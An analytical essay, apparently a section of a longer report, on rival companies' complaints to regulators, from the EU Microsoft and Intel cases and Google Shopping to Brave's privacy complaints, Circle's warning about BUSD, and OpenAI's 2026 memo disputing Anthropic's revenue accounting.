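The European case against Microsoft began in September 1998, when Sun Microsystems, which made servers and their operating system, wrote to Microsoft asking for the technical information it needed to make its servers work smoothly with Windows PCs. Microsoft replied that it had already published what Sun needed. Sun complained to the European Commission on 10 December, and the *Commission Decision of 24.03.2004* (2004) cites that complaint at the outset. The Commission dated the violation from October 1998, the month of Microsoft's reply. Because Sun had asked in writing before it complained, officials had Microsoft's refusal in writing too.

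The Commission soon went beyond Sun's complaint. The Court of First Instance's *Microsoft Corp. v Commission of the European Communities* (2007) records that in February 2000 the Commission opened an investigation on its own initiative into, among other things, the inclusion of Windows Media Player in Windows. It sent Microsoft three sets of charges, and in 2003 it sent formal questions to many companies in the industry. In March 2004 it found two abuses: withholding technical information from makers of competing server software, and tying the media player to Windows. It fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered the company to give the information to any business that wanted to build competing server software, and to offer a version of Windows without the media player.

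Microsoft then settled with the Commission's supporters one after another, starting with Sun nine days after the decision (Microsoft, 2004). It later settled with RealNetworks, which made a competing media player (Microsoft, 2005).

| Who settled | When | Payment | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | April 2004 | $1.95 billion: $700 million for antitrust claims, $900 million for patents, $350 million in advance royalties | Its US lawsuit; it declared its aims in the EU case met |
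| Novell, a maker of server software | November 2004 | $536 million | Its role in the EU case, and most of its antitrust claims |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group | November 2004 | $19.75 million, as reported | Its role in the EU case, a separate EU complaint about Windows XP, and a planned appeal to the US Supreme Court |
| RealNetworks | October 2005 | $761 million: $460 million for antitrust claims, $301 million under music and games deals | Its US lawsuit and its role in the EU and Korean cases |

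The antitrust portions of Microsoft's settlements with Sun, Novell and RealNetworks come to about $1.7 billion, nearly three times the Commission's fine, which was worth roughly $600 million at the time. Much of the settlement money was compensation, since the three companies claimed to have lost business. Their complaints still made Microsoft's conduct much more expensive than the Commission's fine alone did, which ought to deter other companies.

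CCIA's deal with Microsoft is harder to defend, because a trade association has no sales to lose. Microsoft (2004) said its payment covered legal costs and supported future policy work, and Microsoft joined the association as part of the deal. The terms were confidential, but The Register (2004), citing documents obtained by the *Financial Times*, reported that $9.75 million went personally to CCIA's president, Ed Black. Three years earlier, Black had called Microsoft's conduct "consistently, constantly illegal". Nokia left the association, complaining about how it had handled the matter.

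The private deals also fixed less than the official remedy did. The Commission had just ruled that Microsoft illegally withheld technical information in the market where Novell competed, yet the settlement terms Microsoft (2004) announced did not require it to share any technology with Novell. The payment compensated Novell's shareholders, but customers who wanted servers that worked better with Windows got nothing from it. Sun and RealNetworks obtained technical cooperation, though only for their own products.

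The Commission continued its case against Microsoft. Its spokeswoman, Amelia Torres, said that the settlements had not changed Microsoft's conduct and that officials could examine the facts in CCIA's withdrawn complaint themselves, according to AFP's *EU executive says pressing ahead with Microsoft case* (2004). When reporters asked Microsoft's general counsel, Brad Smith, whether the complainants' exits would help the company's appeal, he said, "It can't hurt."

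The departure of some companies from the case seems to have made very little difference. Agence Europe (2004) reported that the judge and the parties had agreed to keep the evidence already submitted, including evidence from the companies that had left. In December 2004 the judge refused to suspend the remedies while the appeal continued.

The European Committee for Interoperable Systems (ECIS), a lobby group whose backers included IBM, Nokia, Oracle and Red Hat, also applied to join the case. It accused Microsoft of "buying off" the Commission's supporters, as BetaNews' *IBM, Nokia, Red Hat Join EU Against MS* (2005) reported. ECIS applied so late that the court let it speak only at the hearing. IBM settled its own antitrust claims for $850 million in July 2005, according to Directions on Microsoft (2005), but ECIS stayed in the case. RealNetworks left after Microsoft paid it to settle,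 but one of its law firms remained as co-counsel for ECIS and another trade group, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *RealNetworks in Landmark Antitrust Victory in European Court of First Instance* (2007), so lawyers who knew the media player arguments could still make them.

In September 2007 the Court of First Instance (2007) upheld both findings and the whole fine. It struck down only the Commission's plan for an outside trustee to monitor Microsoft at the company's expense. A month later Microsoft (2007) dropped its remaining appeals, including one against a €280.5 million fine for failing to document its technical information properly. In 2008 the Commission fined it another €899 million, later reduced to €860 million, for charging too much for that information.

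The remedies had mixed results. The version of Windows without the media player cost the same as the ordinary one, and hardly anyone bought it. The server remedy was more useful. In December 2007 the developers of Samba, free software that lets other servers work with Windows PCs, obtained the specifications for a single payment of €10,000. They benefited from a case that Sun had started and then left more than three years earlier.

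### AMD and a shrinking fine

AMD first complained about Intel in 2000, and the Commission opened an investigation in 2004. In 2009 it fined Intel €1.06 billion for giving computer makers rebates on condition that they bought all or nearly all their processors from Intel, and for paying HP, Acer and Lenovo to delay, cancel or limit products that used AMD's chips. Lawyers call this second practice a "naked restriction" because its only purpose is to hold back a competitor.

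Whether a rebate excludes competitors depends on the size of the discount, how much of the order they can compete for, and their costs. Suppose a computer maker needs 100 chips at a list price of 100 each, and must buy at least 70 from Intel because its customers expect them. Intel offers 10% off the whole order if the maker buys only from Intel, which brings the total to 9,000. If the maker buys 30 chips from AMD, it loses the discount and pays Intel 7,000 for the other 70. AMD must then sell its 30 chips for no more than 2,000, or about 67 each, to match Intel's offer. If a chip costs 70 to make, even a competitor as efficient as Intel would lose money at that price.

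But if the maker could switch 40 chips instead of 30, AMD could charge up to 75 each and make a profit, so the same discount would not exclude a rival as efficient as Intel. A modest error in estimating how much business a customer could have moved can therefore reverse the result.

The General Court upheld the whole decision in 2014. In 2017 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, sent the case back because the General Court had not properly considered Intel's criticisms of these calculations. In 2022 the General Court found errors in the calculations, including in the estimate of how much business Dell could have switched, and annulled the findings on rebates. It left the findings on naked restrictions in place, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains, but cancelled the whole fine because it could not tell how much of the fine related to those restrictions.

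In 2023 the Commission imposed a new fine of €376 million for the naked restrictions alone. In December 2025 the General Court reduced this by about €140 million, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1129/23* (2025). The remaining €237 million is a little over a fifth of the original fine. The allegations that survived are ones an official can check against correspondence and payments. The courts found only that the Commission had not proved the rebates were harmful, and did not decide that they were harmless.

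In November 2009, six months after the European Commission's decision against Intel, Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion to settle their disputes, including a private American antitrust suit and patent claims. In return, AMD agreed to withdraw its complaints to regulators around the world. The Commission went on defending its decision for another 16 years. The Federal Trade Commission brought its own case against Intel a month after AMD settled, and ended it with a settlement in 2010. AMD's settlement is not evidence that its complaint was correct, because Intel paid while all of the Commission's findings still stood. The General Court did not annul the findings on rebates until 2022.

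### Foundem and Google Shopping

Foundem was a British price comparison website run by a married couple, Adam and Shivaun Raff. In 2009 it complained to the Commission that Google pushed competing comparison services down its search results while giving its own shopping service a better display.

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against Google in 2010, then spent years negotiating promises from the company that would have ended the case without a finding against it. The deal failed because other companies objected, according to the law firm Hammarskiöld, and the Commission sent Google formal charges in 2015. On 27 June 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own comparison shopping service at the top of the results page with pictures and text, while competitors appeared as plain links further down.

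Foundem had closed in 2016, according to TechSpot. The official remedy therefore came at least six months too late to help it, and nearly eight years after its complaint. An earlier settlement might have reached Foundem in time, but competitors objected that Google's offers would make them bid for places on the page. Google's eventual compliance plan also relied on an auction. The Commission can impose temporary measures before a final decision, but those it imposed on the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019 were its first in 18 years.

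Google says its 2017 changes have worked well and brought billions of clicks to more than 800 comparison services, according to Search Engine Journal. Those figures show that many services take part, but not that they are profitable or get as many visits as they would have under equal treatment. In March 2024 the Commission began investigating whether Google still favours its own services, this time under the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law that sets rules in advance for the largest online platforms.

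The Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal on 10 September 2024, almost 15 years after Foundem complained. The judges accepted that antitrust law does not exist to keep inefficient competitors in business. Irpa's *The Google Shopping case* explains that they also held that the Commission need not always prove that the conduct could exclude a competitor as efficient as the dominant firm. Intel had benefited when the Commission failed to prove this, but in that case the Commission had chosen to rely on a calculation of whether such a competitor could be excluded.

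The judgment doesn't establish that Foundem would have survived with a fair ranking, and the company would still have to prove what it lost. Its damages claim against Google was pending in London when the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Ruling (Scope of Stage 1 Trial)* (2026) appeared in January. The tribunal must accept the Commission's finding of an infringement that began in the United Kingdom in January 2008, so Foundem doesn't have to prove the violation again for the period the decision covers. Its owners may still receive money, although their website no longer exists.

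The complaint may have mattered more to lawmaking than to Foundem. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said the case had paved the way for the Digital Markets Act, which forbids designated platforms to favor their own services over competitors' in rankings. A company in Foundem's position can now rely on that rule.

### The truce between Microsoft and Google

Microsoft was among the companies that had complained about Google. In April 2016 the two companies confirmed that they had agreed to withdraw their regulatory complaints against each other, a few months after settling their patent lawsuits. Days earlier, the Commission had charged Google with abusing the dominance of its Android phone software. According to Reuters' *Microsoft and Google Withdraw All Regulatory Complaints Against Each Other* (2016), Microsoft attributed its decision to "changing legal priorities".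 Neither company said which complaints it was dropping.

According to the Irish Times' *Microsoft and Google end six-year truce on legal battles*, the companies agreed not to sue each other or complain to regulators about each other until they had tried to resolve the dispute at the highest level internally. The pact expired in April 2021, when they decided not to renew it. By then they were quarrelling in public, notably over proposals to make Google pay news publishers.

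The agreement shows that a company can trade away a complaint. Each side gave up a way of hurting the other in return for protection, and the exchange did not depend on whether the complaints were true. If Microsoft's complaints were sound, the Commission lost the help of a well-informed source. If they were not, officials had spent time on allegations that Microsoft was willing to drop for unrelated reasons.

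Gershgorn (2021), in *Big Tech gears up for a regulatory mud fight*, asked whether the pact was collusion and noted that regulators did not seem to think so. The companies had a reasonable case for the pact, since talking first can resolve a dispute faster than an investigation. But executives who settle privately have no reason to include customers or smaller competitors in the solution.

The truce between Microsoft and Google had little visible effect on open cases, because other complainants remained and the Commission already had its own evidence. It fined Google over shopping in 2017 and over Android in 2018. The truce may also have prevented some cases from being opened, but that is much harder to see. In 2019 Microsoft changed its licensing rules in a way Google later condemned as anticompetitive. Google complained to the Commission only in 2024, three years after the truce ended,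 though it may have had other reasons to wait.

### Two bidders for a complaint about cloud licences

Many businesses rent computing power from cloud providers and want to run Microsoft's programs on it. Microsoft sells both the programs and its own cloud service, Azure. In November 2022, Cloud Infrastructure Services Providers in Europe (CISPE), a trade group of mostly small providers, complained to the European Commission that Microsoft's licensing terms made it harder for customers to choose other clouds. Amazon, the world's largest cloud provider, was also a member.

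Microsoft opened talks with CISPE in February 2024, and the group dropped its complaint in July. The settlement was worth about $22 million and gave members access to improved Azure features, according to ITPro's *Google tried to scupper Microsoft’s CISPE settlement with a $512 million sweetener*. It did not cover Amazon. The Commission had not opened formal proceedings, so the agreement ended the matter without an official finding on whether Microsoft's licences were lawful.

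Days earlier, according to confidential documents reported by Fortune (2024), Google had offered about €470 million on condition that CISPE kept its complaint going. The total was far larger than Microsoft's, but Data Center Dynamics put the cash at only €14 million, with €455 million in software licences spread over five years. Amazon reportedly contributed €6 million. Even if that came on top of Google's cash, the members would have received about €20 million in cash, roughly what Microsoft was paying. Licences cost a software company very little to provide, and they would have tied the members more closely to Google. A large majority of the members voted for Microsoft's offer.

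Microsoft wanted the complaint to disappear and Google wanted an investigation of its competitor, so neither bidder was seeking a ruling on the merits. A subsidy like Google's can serve the public if small companies have a sound case and cannot afford to pursue it. But officials who think they are hearing from a group of small European firms may be hearing from a much larger company, and the Commission can allow for that only if it knows who is paying.

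In September 2024 Google filed its own complaint, alleging that Microsoft charged customers a 400% mark-up to run Windows Server on competing clouds. It withdrew the complaint on 28 November 2025, about a week after the Commission opened two investigations into whether the Digital Markets Act should apply to Azure and Amazon's cloud service. A third inquiry was to examine whether the law's rules suit cloud computing. BetaNews' *Google has dropped its antitrust complaint against Microsoft in the EU* reports that Google said the new process would address its concerns. There is no sign that Microsoft paid for this withdrawal, and Google had good reason to be satisfied, since the investigations covered its two larger competitors but not Google itself. Amazon, which had reportedly helped fund the effort to sustain a complaint against Microsoft, was now under investigation itself.

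### Why some cases outlive their complainants

A private settlement cannot bind the Commission, which may continue on its own initiative and can compel companies to answer questions whether or not they still support the case. But it loses the complainant's voluntary help, such as engineers who can explain why a document matters or lawyers who can answer the target's experts. How much this weakens the case depends mainly on what officials have gathered before the complainant withdraws.

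In the European Microsoft case, the Commission already had almost everything it needed from rivals when they withdrew. Sun, Novell, CCIA and RealNetworks all left after its decision, and the court kept their evidence. AMD also settled after the Commission's decision against Intel, and the US Federal Trade Commission had been using its own powers to investigate Intel since 2008. CISPE, however, left before the Commission had opened proceedings, so officials would have had to build most of the file themselves. The Commission announced a formal inquiry into Azure 16 months later, under a different law. Officials may have been working on the problem in the meantime, with or without CISPE's material.

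A case is also more likely to survive when other companies share the grievance and can take the complainant's place, as ECIS did. A trade association isn't a reliable substitute, because its officers can settle on terms that some members oppose, as CCIA's did. Free software groups were harder to buy off because their members wanted the technical information itself, and paying one organisation would not have provided it to everyone who used the software.

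If officials are pursuing only the harm to one company, compensating that company removes much of the reason for the case. The Commission had treated Microsoft's conduct as a problem for every maker of server software and every buyer of Windows, so Microsoft's payment to Novell did not solve it.

Four disputes are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, especially since they tend to occur together. Cases that have run for years have more evidence, more supporters and officials with more at stake in the outcome. The known cases probably also make enforcement look more robust than it is. A target can buy off a complainant most cheaply before officials open a file, and such a payment may leave no public trace.

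## What happened when rivals raised privacy or securities concerns?

In the antitrust cases, the complainant was usually one of the victims. Netscape, for instance, had lost business because of the contracts it reported. But a company that reports a competitor for mishandling personal data or misleading investors is describing harm to other people, so officials can learn little from its own losses about how serious the harm is.

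Privacy regulators agreed with much of what rivals told them, but they acted slowly and imposed small penalties. In the main financial case, a regulator stopped the sale of a rival product within months, apparently for reasons that only partly matched the complaint. OpenAI's attack on Anthropic's revenue figures has led to no known regulatory action.

### Brave and Google's advertising auctions

Brave makes a web browser that blocks most online advertising and tracking. On 12 September 2018 its chief policy officer, Johnny Ryan, complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which supervises Google for the EU because Google's European headquarters are in Dublin. Lowenstein Sandler's *Fear of Brave* explains that Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, a non-profit, and the academic Michael Veale sent an almost identical complaint to the British regulator the same day.

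The complaints were about real-time bidding. When someone opens a web page, software on the page sends a description of the visitor to many advertising companies, which bid within a fraction of a second for the right to show an advert. The description can include the visitor's location and the subject of the page, such as an illness or a religion. All the companies that receive it keep access to this data, even if they lose the auction. Ryan argued that nobody could control what the companies did with the data, and that the system therefore broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

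Brave had a commercial interest in a ban on broadcasting user data. In April 2019 it launched its own advertising system, which picks adverts on the user's device and doesn't broadcast anything about the user. A ban would therefore have hurt Google without affecting Brave.

The GDPR gives the right to complain to individuals whose data a company has handled, and a company has no personal data of its own. Ryan therefore complained as a web user, with Brave's support. In May 2019 the Data Protection Commission (2019) opened a formal inquiry into Google's auction system. It attributed the inquiry to its own continuing work on online advertising and to "a number of submissions", of which it named only Ryan's. Brave's *Google faces first investigation by its European lead authority for “suspected infringement”* (2019) gives the company more of the credit, but the complaint clearly mattered even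 in the regulator's account. Reuters (2019) reported Google's reply that it held the buyers on its system to "stringent policies and standards".

Ryan then sent the DPC more evidence. According to Brave, Google's system was active on more than 8.4 million websites and sent data about their visitors to over 2,000 companies, hundreds of billions of times a day. These are the complainant's figures, but the British regulator's study, published in June 2019, supported the main allegation. It concluded that the industry was unlawfully processing sensitive data without explicit consent.

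The concerns were valid, but they did not lead to a quick remedy. The British regulator paused its work in May 2020 because of the pandemic. In March 2022 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group that Ryan had joined, took the DPC to court over the delay. Six years after opening its inquiry, the DPC had still not published a decision.

The one notable sanction came in February 2022, when Belgium's regulator fined IAB Europe, an advertising trade body, €250,000 over the system behind many websites' consent pop-ups. The regulator was acting on complaints from Ryan and several digital rights groups. A Brussels court annulled the decision in 2025 because of procedural errors, but confirmed the main violations and imposed the same fine.

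Brave wanted more than a change to the auctions. In a second complaint in 2020, it argued that Google could not legally reuse data collected for one purpose across its other businesses. Ryan told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that enforcing this rule could leave users and the market to decide whether to "functionally break up Google". Brave also wrote to the European Commission and to the German, British, French and Irish competition authorities. Enforcing the privacy rule would have given Brave much of what an antitrust case might, without anyone having to prove that Google was dominant.

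AdExchanger's *Johnny Ryan Exits Brave With Plans To Push Hard For GDPR Enforcement* reported that Ryan later left the company and continued the campaign from two non-profits. By then he had helped to file complaints in 16 European countries. Brave could not have settled this dispute as Sun and AMD had settled theirs, because the complainant was Ryan himself.

### Advertisers against a privacy prompt

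In France, the complainants challenged a feature that protects privacy. Since April 2021, Apple's App Tracking Transparency has required iPhone and iPad apps to show a prompt before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. Many users refuse, which makes targeted advertising harder to sell.

Three French trade bodies for online advertising and media buying complained to the competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, and a group of online publishers later joined them. Their members earned money from tracking. In *The Alliance Digitale, the Geste, the SRI, et the Udecam welcome* (2025), the four groups describe the result as an acknowledgement that Apple's system was illegal, which goes further than the authority did.

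In 2021 the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, refused to suspend Apple's tracking prompt while it investigated. In March 2025 it fined Apple €150 million for the period from April 2021 to July 2023. The authority's *Targeted advertising* states that the prompt's aim was not a problem in itself, but that the way Apple implemented it was neither necessary nor proportionate. French law already required apps to ask for consent to advertising cookies and similar tools, and Apple's prompt did not satisfy that requirement, so publishers had to show a second pop-up. Users had to agree to tracking twice but could refuse it once. The authority thought this hurt small publishers most, because they depend heavily on data from other companies.

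Apple had also applied looser rules to itself, at first using people's data for its own advertising without asking for their consent. France's privacy regulator had already fined Apple €8 million for this in December 2022, after a complaint from France Digitale, a lobby group for start-ups. That complaint was also commercial, but the natural way to resolve it was to give users more privacy.

Apple could have resolved the competition complaint by letting one prompt count for both purposes, which would have saved publishers trouble without harming users. It could also have shown itself the same prompt, or dropped the prompt altogether, which the advertisers would have liked best but which would have left users with less control. The authority ordered no specific change and left Apple to decide how to comply, according to Capital Brief's *Apple hit with €150m fine over tracking system*. That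 kept the complainants from designing the remedy, but it also left Apple free to drop the prompt. In October 2025 Apple warned that pressure from regulators might force it to withdraw the prompt in Europe.

The French fine was the first by any antitrust authority over the prompt, Loeve and Foo reported for Reuters. Italy's competition authority followed with a fine of about €98 million in December 2025, which makes it less likely that the French officials had simply adopted the advertisers' view. Apple has appealed the French fine. In April 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal refused to exclude the trade bodies from the appeal but had not yet ruled on the merits, according to *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*, an entry in an online case tracker.

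### A competitor's right to sue over privacy

Brave had to wait for a regulator, but in some EU countries a company can now take a competitor to court over a privacy violation, as a result of a dispute between two German pharmacists. One, trading as Lindenapotheke, sold medicines through Amazon's marketplace. The other sued, arguing that an order for medicine reveals something about the customer's health, so the seller needed the customer's explicit consent to process it.

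The suit relied on Germany's law against unfair competition. Under that law, a company acts unfairly if it breaks a rule meant to regulate market conduct and the violation could appreciably harm consumers, competitors or other market participants (Fratini 2024). Any competitor may then ask for an injunction without showing that the violation caused it any particular loss, so the German rule is much easier for plaintiffs to meet than the American requirement of antitrust injury.

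Two German courts ruled for the plaintiff. However, the GDPR's own list of remedies mentions regulators, the people whose data is at stake and certain non-profit bodies, but not competitors. Germany's Federal Court of Justice therefore asked the EU Court of Justice whether the list excluded competitors.

On 4 October 2024, in case C-21/23, the Court held that the GDPR does not stop a country from letting competitors sue on this basis. According to LexBlog, the Court reasoned that EU lawmakers had not tried to harmonise every remedy, and that an injunction won by a competitor could be particularly effective because it can prevent violations affecting many people at once. The Court also held that the order details were health data, even though the medicines needed no prescription. The German court ruled for the plaintiff in March 2025.

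The Lindenapotheke judgment lets countries allow competitors to sue over privacy violations but does not require them to, so it does not help competitors in countries without a law like Germany's. Vandendriessche (2024), in *Using Data Protection Law to Fight Data-Related Anticompetitive Conduct*, connects it with the Court's 2023 ruling on Meta, which allowed a competition authority to consider privacy violations when deciding whether a company had abused its dominance. Where national law allows these suits, a competitor does not have to persuade an authority, and the defendant does not have to be dominant. The defendant in Lindenapotheke, for example, was a pharmacy.

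These private lawsuits give a complainant a stronger threat than going to a regulator would, because a German court has to rule on a properly argued claim, while a regulator may leave a complaint undecided for years. A small business that receives a lawyer's letter about its privacy notice may well pay without checking whether the claim is sound. German lawmakers had foreseen this, and since 2020 a competitor who sends a warning letter about a GDPR violation cannot recover the cost of the letter from a business with fewer than 250 employees.

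### Facebook's hidden campaigns

Brave and the French advertisers complained under their own names. Facebook twice paid others to raise concerns about a competitor without mentioning Facebook.

In May 2011 the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller urged American journalists and bloggers to write about Social Circle, a Google feature that used people's public connections on other websites to personalise search results. The firm offered to help Christopher Soghoian, a privacy researcher, write an opinion piece. He asked who the client was, and when the firm would not say, he published the emails. *USA Today* reported on the campaign and found its claims largely untrue. Dan Lyons then revealed in the *Daily Beast* that the client was Facebook.

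Facebook admitted hiring the firm but denied that it had wanted a smear campaign. The pitch was partly true. Google did collect information about people's connections, including from Facebook, without asking them first. But the information was public, and the firm had described the feature as a sweeping intrusion into private life. The firm also suggested that Google was violating a privacy settlement it had reached with the FTC a few weeks earlier.

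The FTC is not known to have acted on this. Its settlement with Google had followed a privacy group's complaint about a different product. In 2012 it fined Google $22.5 million for violating that settlement, but that was for misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking, which a Stanford researcher had exposed. Facebook itself settled FTC privacy charges in November 2011, six months after the campaign.

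The second campaign targeted TikTok. In March 2022 Taylor Lorenz and Drew Harwell reported in the *Washington Post* that Meta, formerly Facebook, had hired Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. The firm placed opinion pieces and letters in regional newspapers and encouraged local reporters to cover dangerous TikTok trends. Its staff wanted to present TikTok as the real threat to children while Meta was taking most of the criticism. Meta defended the campaign, saying all platforms should face scrutiny in keeping with their growth.

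Some of the stories were poor evidence against TikTok. Lorenz and Harwell found that rumours of a "slap a teacher" challenge had spread on Facebook and that no such challenge existed on TikTok. The "devious licks" trend, in which pupils stole or damaged school property, was real, and TikTok had removed videos of it, but the *Post* traced the early rumours about it to Facebook too. The wider concern about children was better founded, since the FTC had fined the company behind TikTok $5.7 million in 2019 for illegally collecting children's data.

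Several state attorneys general announced an investigation into TikTok's effects on young people on 2 March 2022, four weeks before the *Post* exposed the campaign. The planted stories may have made the subject more attractive to them, but none is known to have cited the campaign, and a group of states had already opened a similar investigation into Meta's Instagram in November 2021. Many states later sued both companies, so if Meta hoped to draw attention away from itself, it failed.

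Secrecy does more damage than exaggeration here, because reporters could check whether TikTok hosted the videos, but readers of a worried parent's letter have no reason to wonder whether a competitor helped place it.

### Circle and the Binance dollar

A stablecoin is a digital token that is supposed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar, because its issuer holds enough reserves to buy back every token. The American company Circle issues one called USDC. Paxos, a New York company, issued a competing token called BUSD, which carried the name of Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) supervised both Circle and Paxos.

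In September 2022 Binance gave Circle a new reason to dislike BUSD by announcing that it would automatically convert its customers' USDC balances into BUSD. That autumn Circle cited public blockchain data in telling the NYDFS that Binance was not holding enough reserves for tokens it had issued, according to an anonymous source in Bloomberg's *Stablecoin Issuer Circle Warned New York Regulator About Rival Binance's Token* (2023).

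There were two tokens. Paxos issued BUSD on the Ethereum blockchain and kept dollars or similar assets in reserve. Binance locked up some of these tokens and issued copies that worked on other blockchains. It was supposed to hold one Paxos token for every copy. With only 80 tokens locked up for 100 copies, it could have failed to pay the last 20 holders if everyone had asked for their money at once. Ledger Insights' *Circle allegedly complained to regulator re Binance stablecoin* concluded that Circle was probably complaining about Binance's copies, not the original tokens.

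On that reading, the complaint was largely right. In January 2023, after outside analysts found gaps that sometimes exceeded $1 billion, Binance acknowledged that it had not always kept the copies fully backed. Its customers do not seem to have lost money as a result, and Binance said it had since fixed the process. Blockchain records are among the easiest evidence to check, and the regulator could read them without trusting Circle.

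On 13 February 2023 the NYDFS ordered Paxos to stop issuing BUSD. The Block's *Circle warned regulator about rival Binance stablecoin last year, Bloomberg says* reported that the department cited unresolved issues with Paxos's oversight of its relationship with Binance. The department also said publicly that it had authorised the Ethereum token but never Binance's copies. Its concerns were therefore at least related to Circle's complaint.

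It is harder to say whether the complaint caused the order. The NYDFS did not publicly credit Circle. By February the analysts' findings were public, and the collapse of the exchange FTX in November 2022 had made regulators more suspicious of the industry. A Circle spokesperson denied that the company had played a decisive part, saying that New York's regulator did not need a single company to point out "a widely evidenced and reported situation" (Blockworks, *Rival Stablecoin Warned NY Financial Watchdog About BUSD*). Circle may have wanted to avoid looking like an informer, but it was right that the information was available elsewhere. The complaint came months before the public findings, so it may at most have brought the order forward.

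The order hurt Paxos much more than Binance. BUSD, then worth about $16 billion, had brought in 95% of Paxos's revenue, according to Fortune (2023). Paxos had kept its own tokens backed and continued to redeem them at a dollar each. But New York had licensed Paxos, not Binance, so Paxos was the company it could stop.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, had meanwhile told Paxos that it might sue on the theory that BUSD was an unregistered security, an issue unrelated to reserves. In June 2024 a federal judge dismissed the SEC's claim about BUSD in a separate case against Binance, and in July the SEC closed its inquiry into Paxos without taking action.

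New York's case ended in August 2025 with a settlement in which Paxos agreed to pay a $26.5 million penalty and spend another $22 million on improving its compliance. The NYDFS had found that Paxos did not check Binance properly and had weak controls against money laundering. These were serious failings, but they weren't what Circle had reportedly complained about. Enforcers that start looking at a company often find other problems, so a complaint can be useful even if officials never rule on its main allegation.

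Circle did not gain much from BUSD's disappearance. In March 2023, a month after the order, USDC briefly fell below $1 because Circle had kept $3.3 billion of its reserves at Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. USDC in circulation fell sharply that year, and much of the business went to Tether, the largest stablecoin issuer. By late 2024 Circle was paying Binance to promote USDC, with an initial fee of about $60 million.

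### Why the SEC pays individuals and not companies

A rival company that reports securities fraud can't claim a reward for it. Since 2010 the SEC has paid people between 10% and 30% of the money collected when their information leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in penalties. The statute defines a whistleblower as an individual, or two or more acting together, and the SEC's rules explicitly exclude companies.

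A company can still send a tip, and the SEC can act on it. An employee can also apply for an award personally, but must voluntarily provide original information based on their own knowledge or analysis. Officers and directors usually cannot use allegations they heard from someone else at the company.

American law treats some corporate informants differently. The False Claims Act lets a company sue over fraud against the government, on the government's behalf, and keep a share of the money recovered. University Loft, a furniture maker, accused a competitor of evading import duties on Chinese bedroom furniture. The competitor settled for $15 million in 2015, and University Loft received $2.25 million.

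The SEC's rule denying awards to companies saves public money, since a rival often has enough reason to complain without one. But it also removes an incentive to be accurate, because the SEC pays awards only when a case succeeds. Without an award, a company gains only from the damage to its competitor, whether or not its tip was right.

### OpenAI's quarrel with Anthropic over revenue

In April 2026 the press obtained a memo in which Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told staff that Anthropic was overstating its revenue. Nusca (2026) covered the accusation for Fortune in *OpenAI revenue chief accuses rival Anthropic of goosing revenue projections*. Anthropic's *run rate*, meaning recent revenue projected over a full year, was then about $30 billion, but Dresser put the true figure about $8 billion lower. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI exec reveals new strategy in leaked memo*,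 the lower figure would have put Anthropic just behind OpenAI, whose run rate was around $24 billion, instead of ahead of it.

The dispute was about sales through cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, which offer Anthropic's models to their own customers. If a customer pays $100 and the provider keeps, say, $25, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $25 of expenses. OpenAI would record only $75 of revenue on some of its partner sales. Either way, the AI company is left with $75. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that both methods can comply with American accounting rules, depending on who controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the service. Both companies said they followed standard practice, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's $852 billion valuation is under scrutiny from its own investors*.

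Dresser was therefore right that the two figures were not comparable, but that doesn't make Anthropic's figure improper. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) noted that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing later confirmed that the company counts these sales in full.

OpenAI's figures then caused the same confusion. In September 2026 the press reported that its run rate was nearly $70 billion, when it was actually $50 billion. Mills found that the higher number came from information given to investors who had wanted to see OpenAI's revenue calculated by Anthropic's method. That method added $20 billion, or 29% of the larger figure. Dresser had estimated that it accounted for 27% of Anthropic's figure.

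No regulator is known to have acted on the memo, and there is no sign that OpenAI complained to one. SEC staff generally review the documents for a stock market listing and may ask for changes, according to Deep Quarry, an accounting newsletter. They would have reviewed Anthropic's filing even without Dresser's memo. The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has judged the document's accuracy.

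People other than rivals did take concerns about the two companies' finances to officials. In May 2026 ten state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's future listing closely, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026). They cited reported links between the personal investments of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and companies that did business with OpenAI. Neither their request nor an earlier SEC inquiry into whether OpenAI had misled investors followed from a rival's complaint. The inquiry began after OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 and accused him of not being consistently candid, as PYMNTS reported.

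Anthropic's accounts also drew criticism from outside the industry. *Block the IPO* (Scherer, 2026) urged the SEC to stop the listing. Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, objected to the treatment of cloud sales and to run rates in general. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had announced a run rate of $9 billion, although it had earned only about $5 billion in the previous three years combined. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) asked the SEC to request more information. It noted that Anthropic earned more than 40% of its revenue through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but did not disclose how much it earned through each or paid to each.

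In a letter on 27 October, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Anthropic, among other things, how much of its growth came from customers without investment or financing ties to it. Yang (2026), writing for the Chinese news site DoNews, found no public sign that the letter had delayed the listing. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the company's shares began trading on 19 November.

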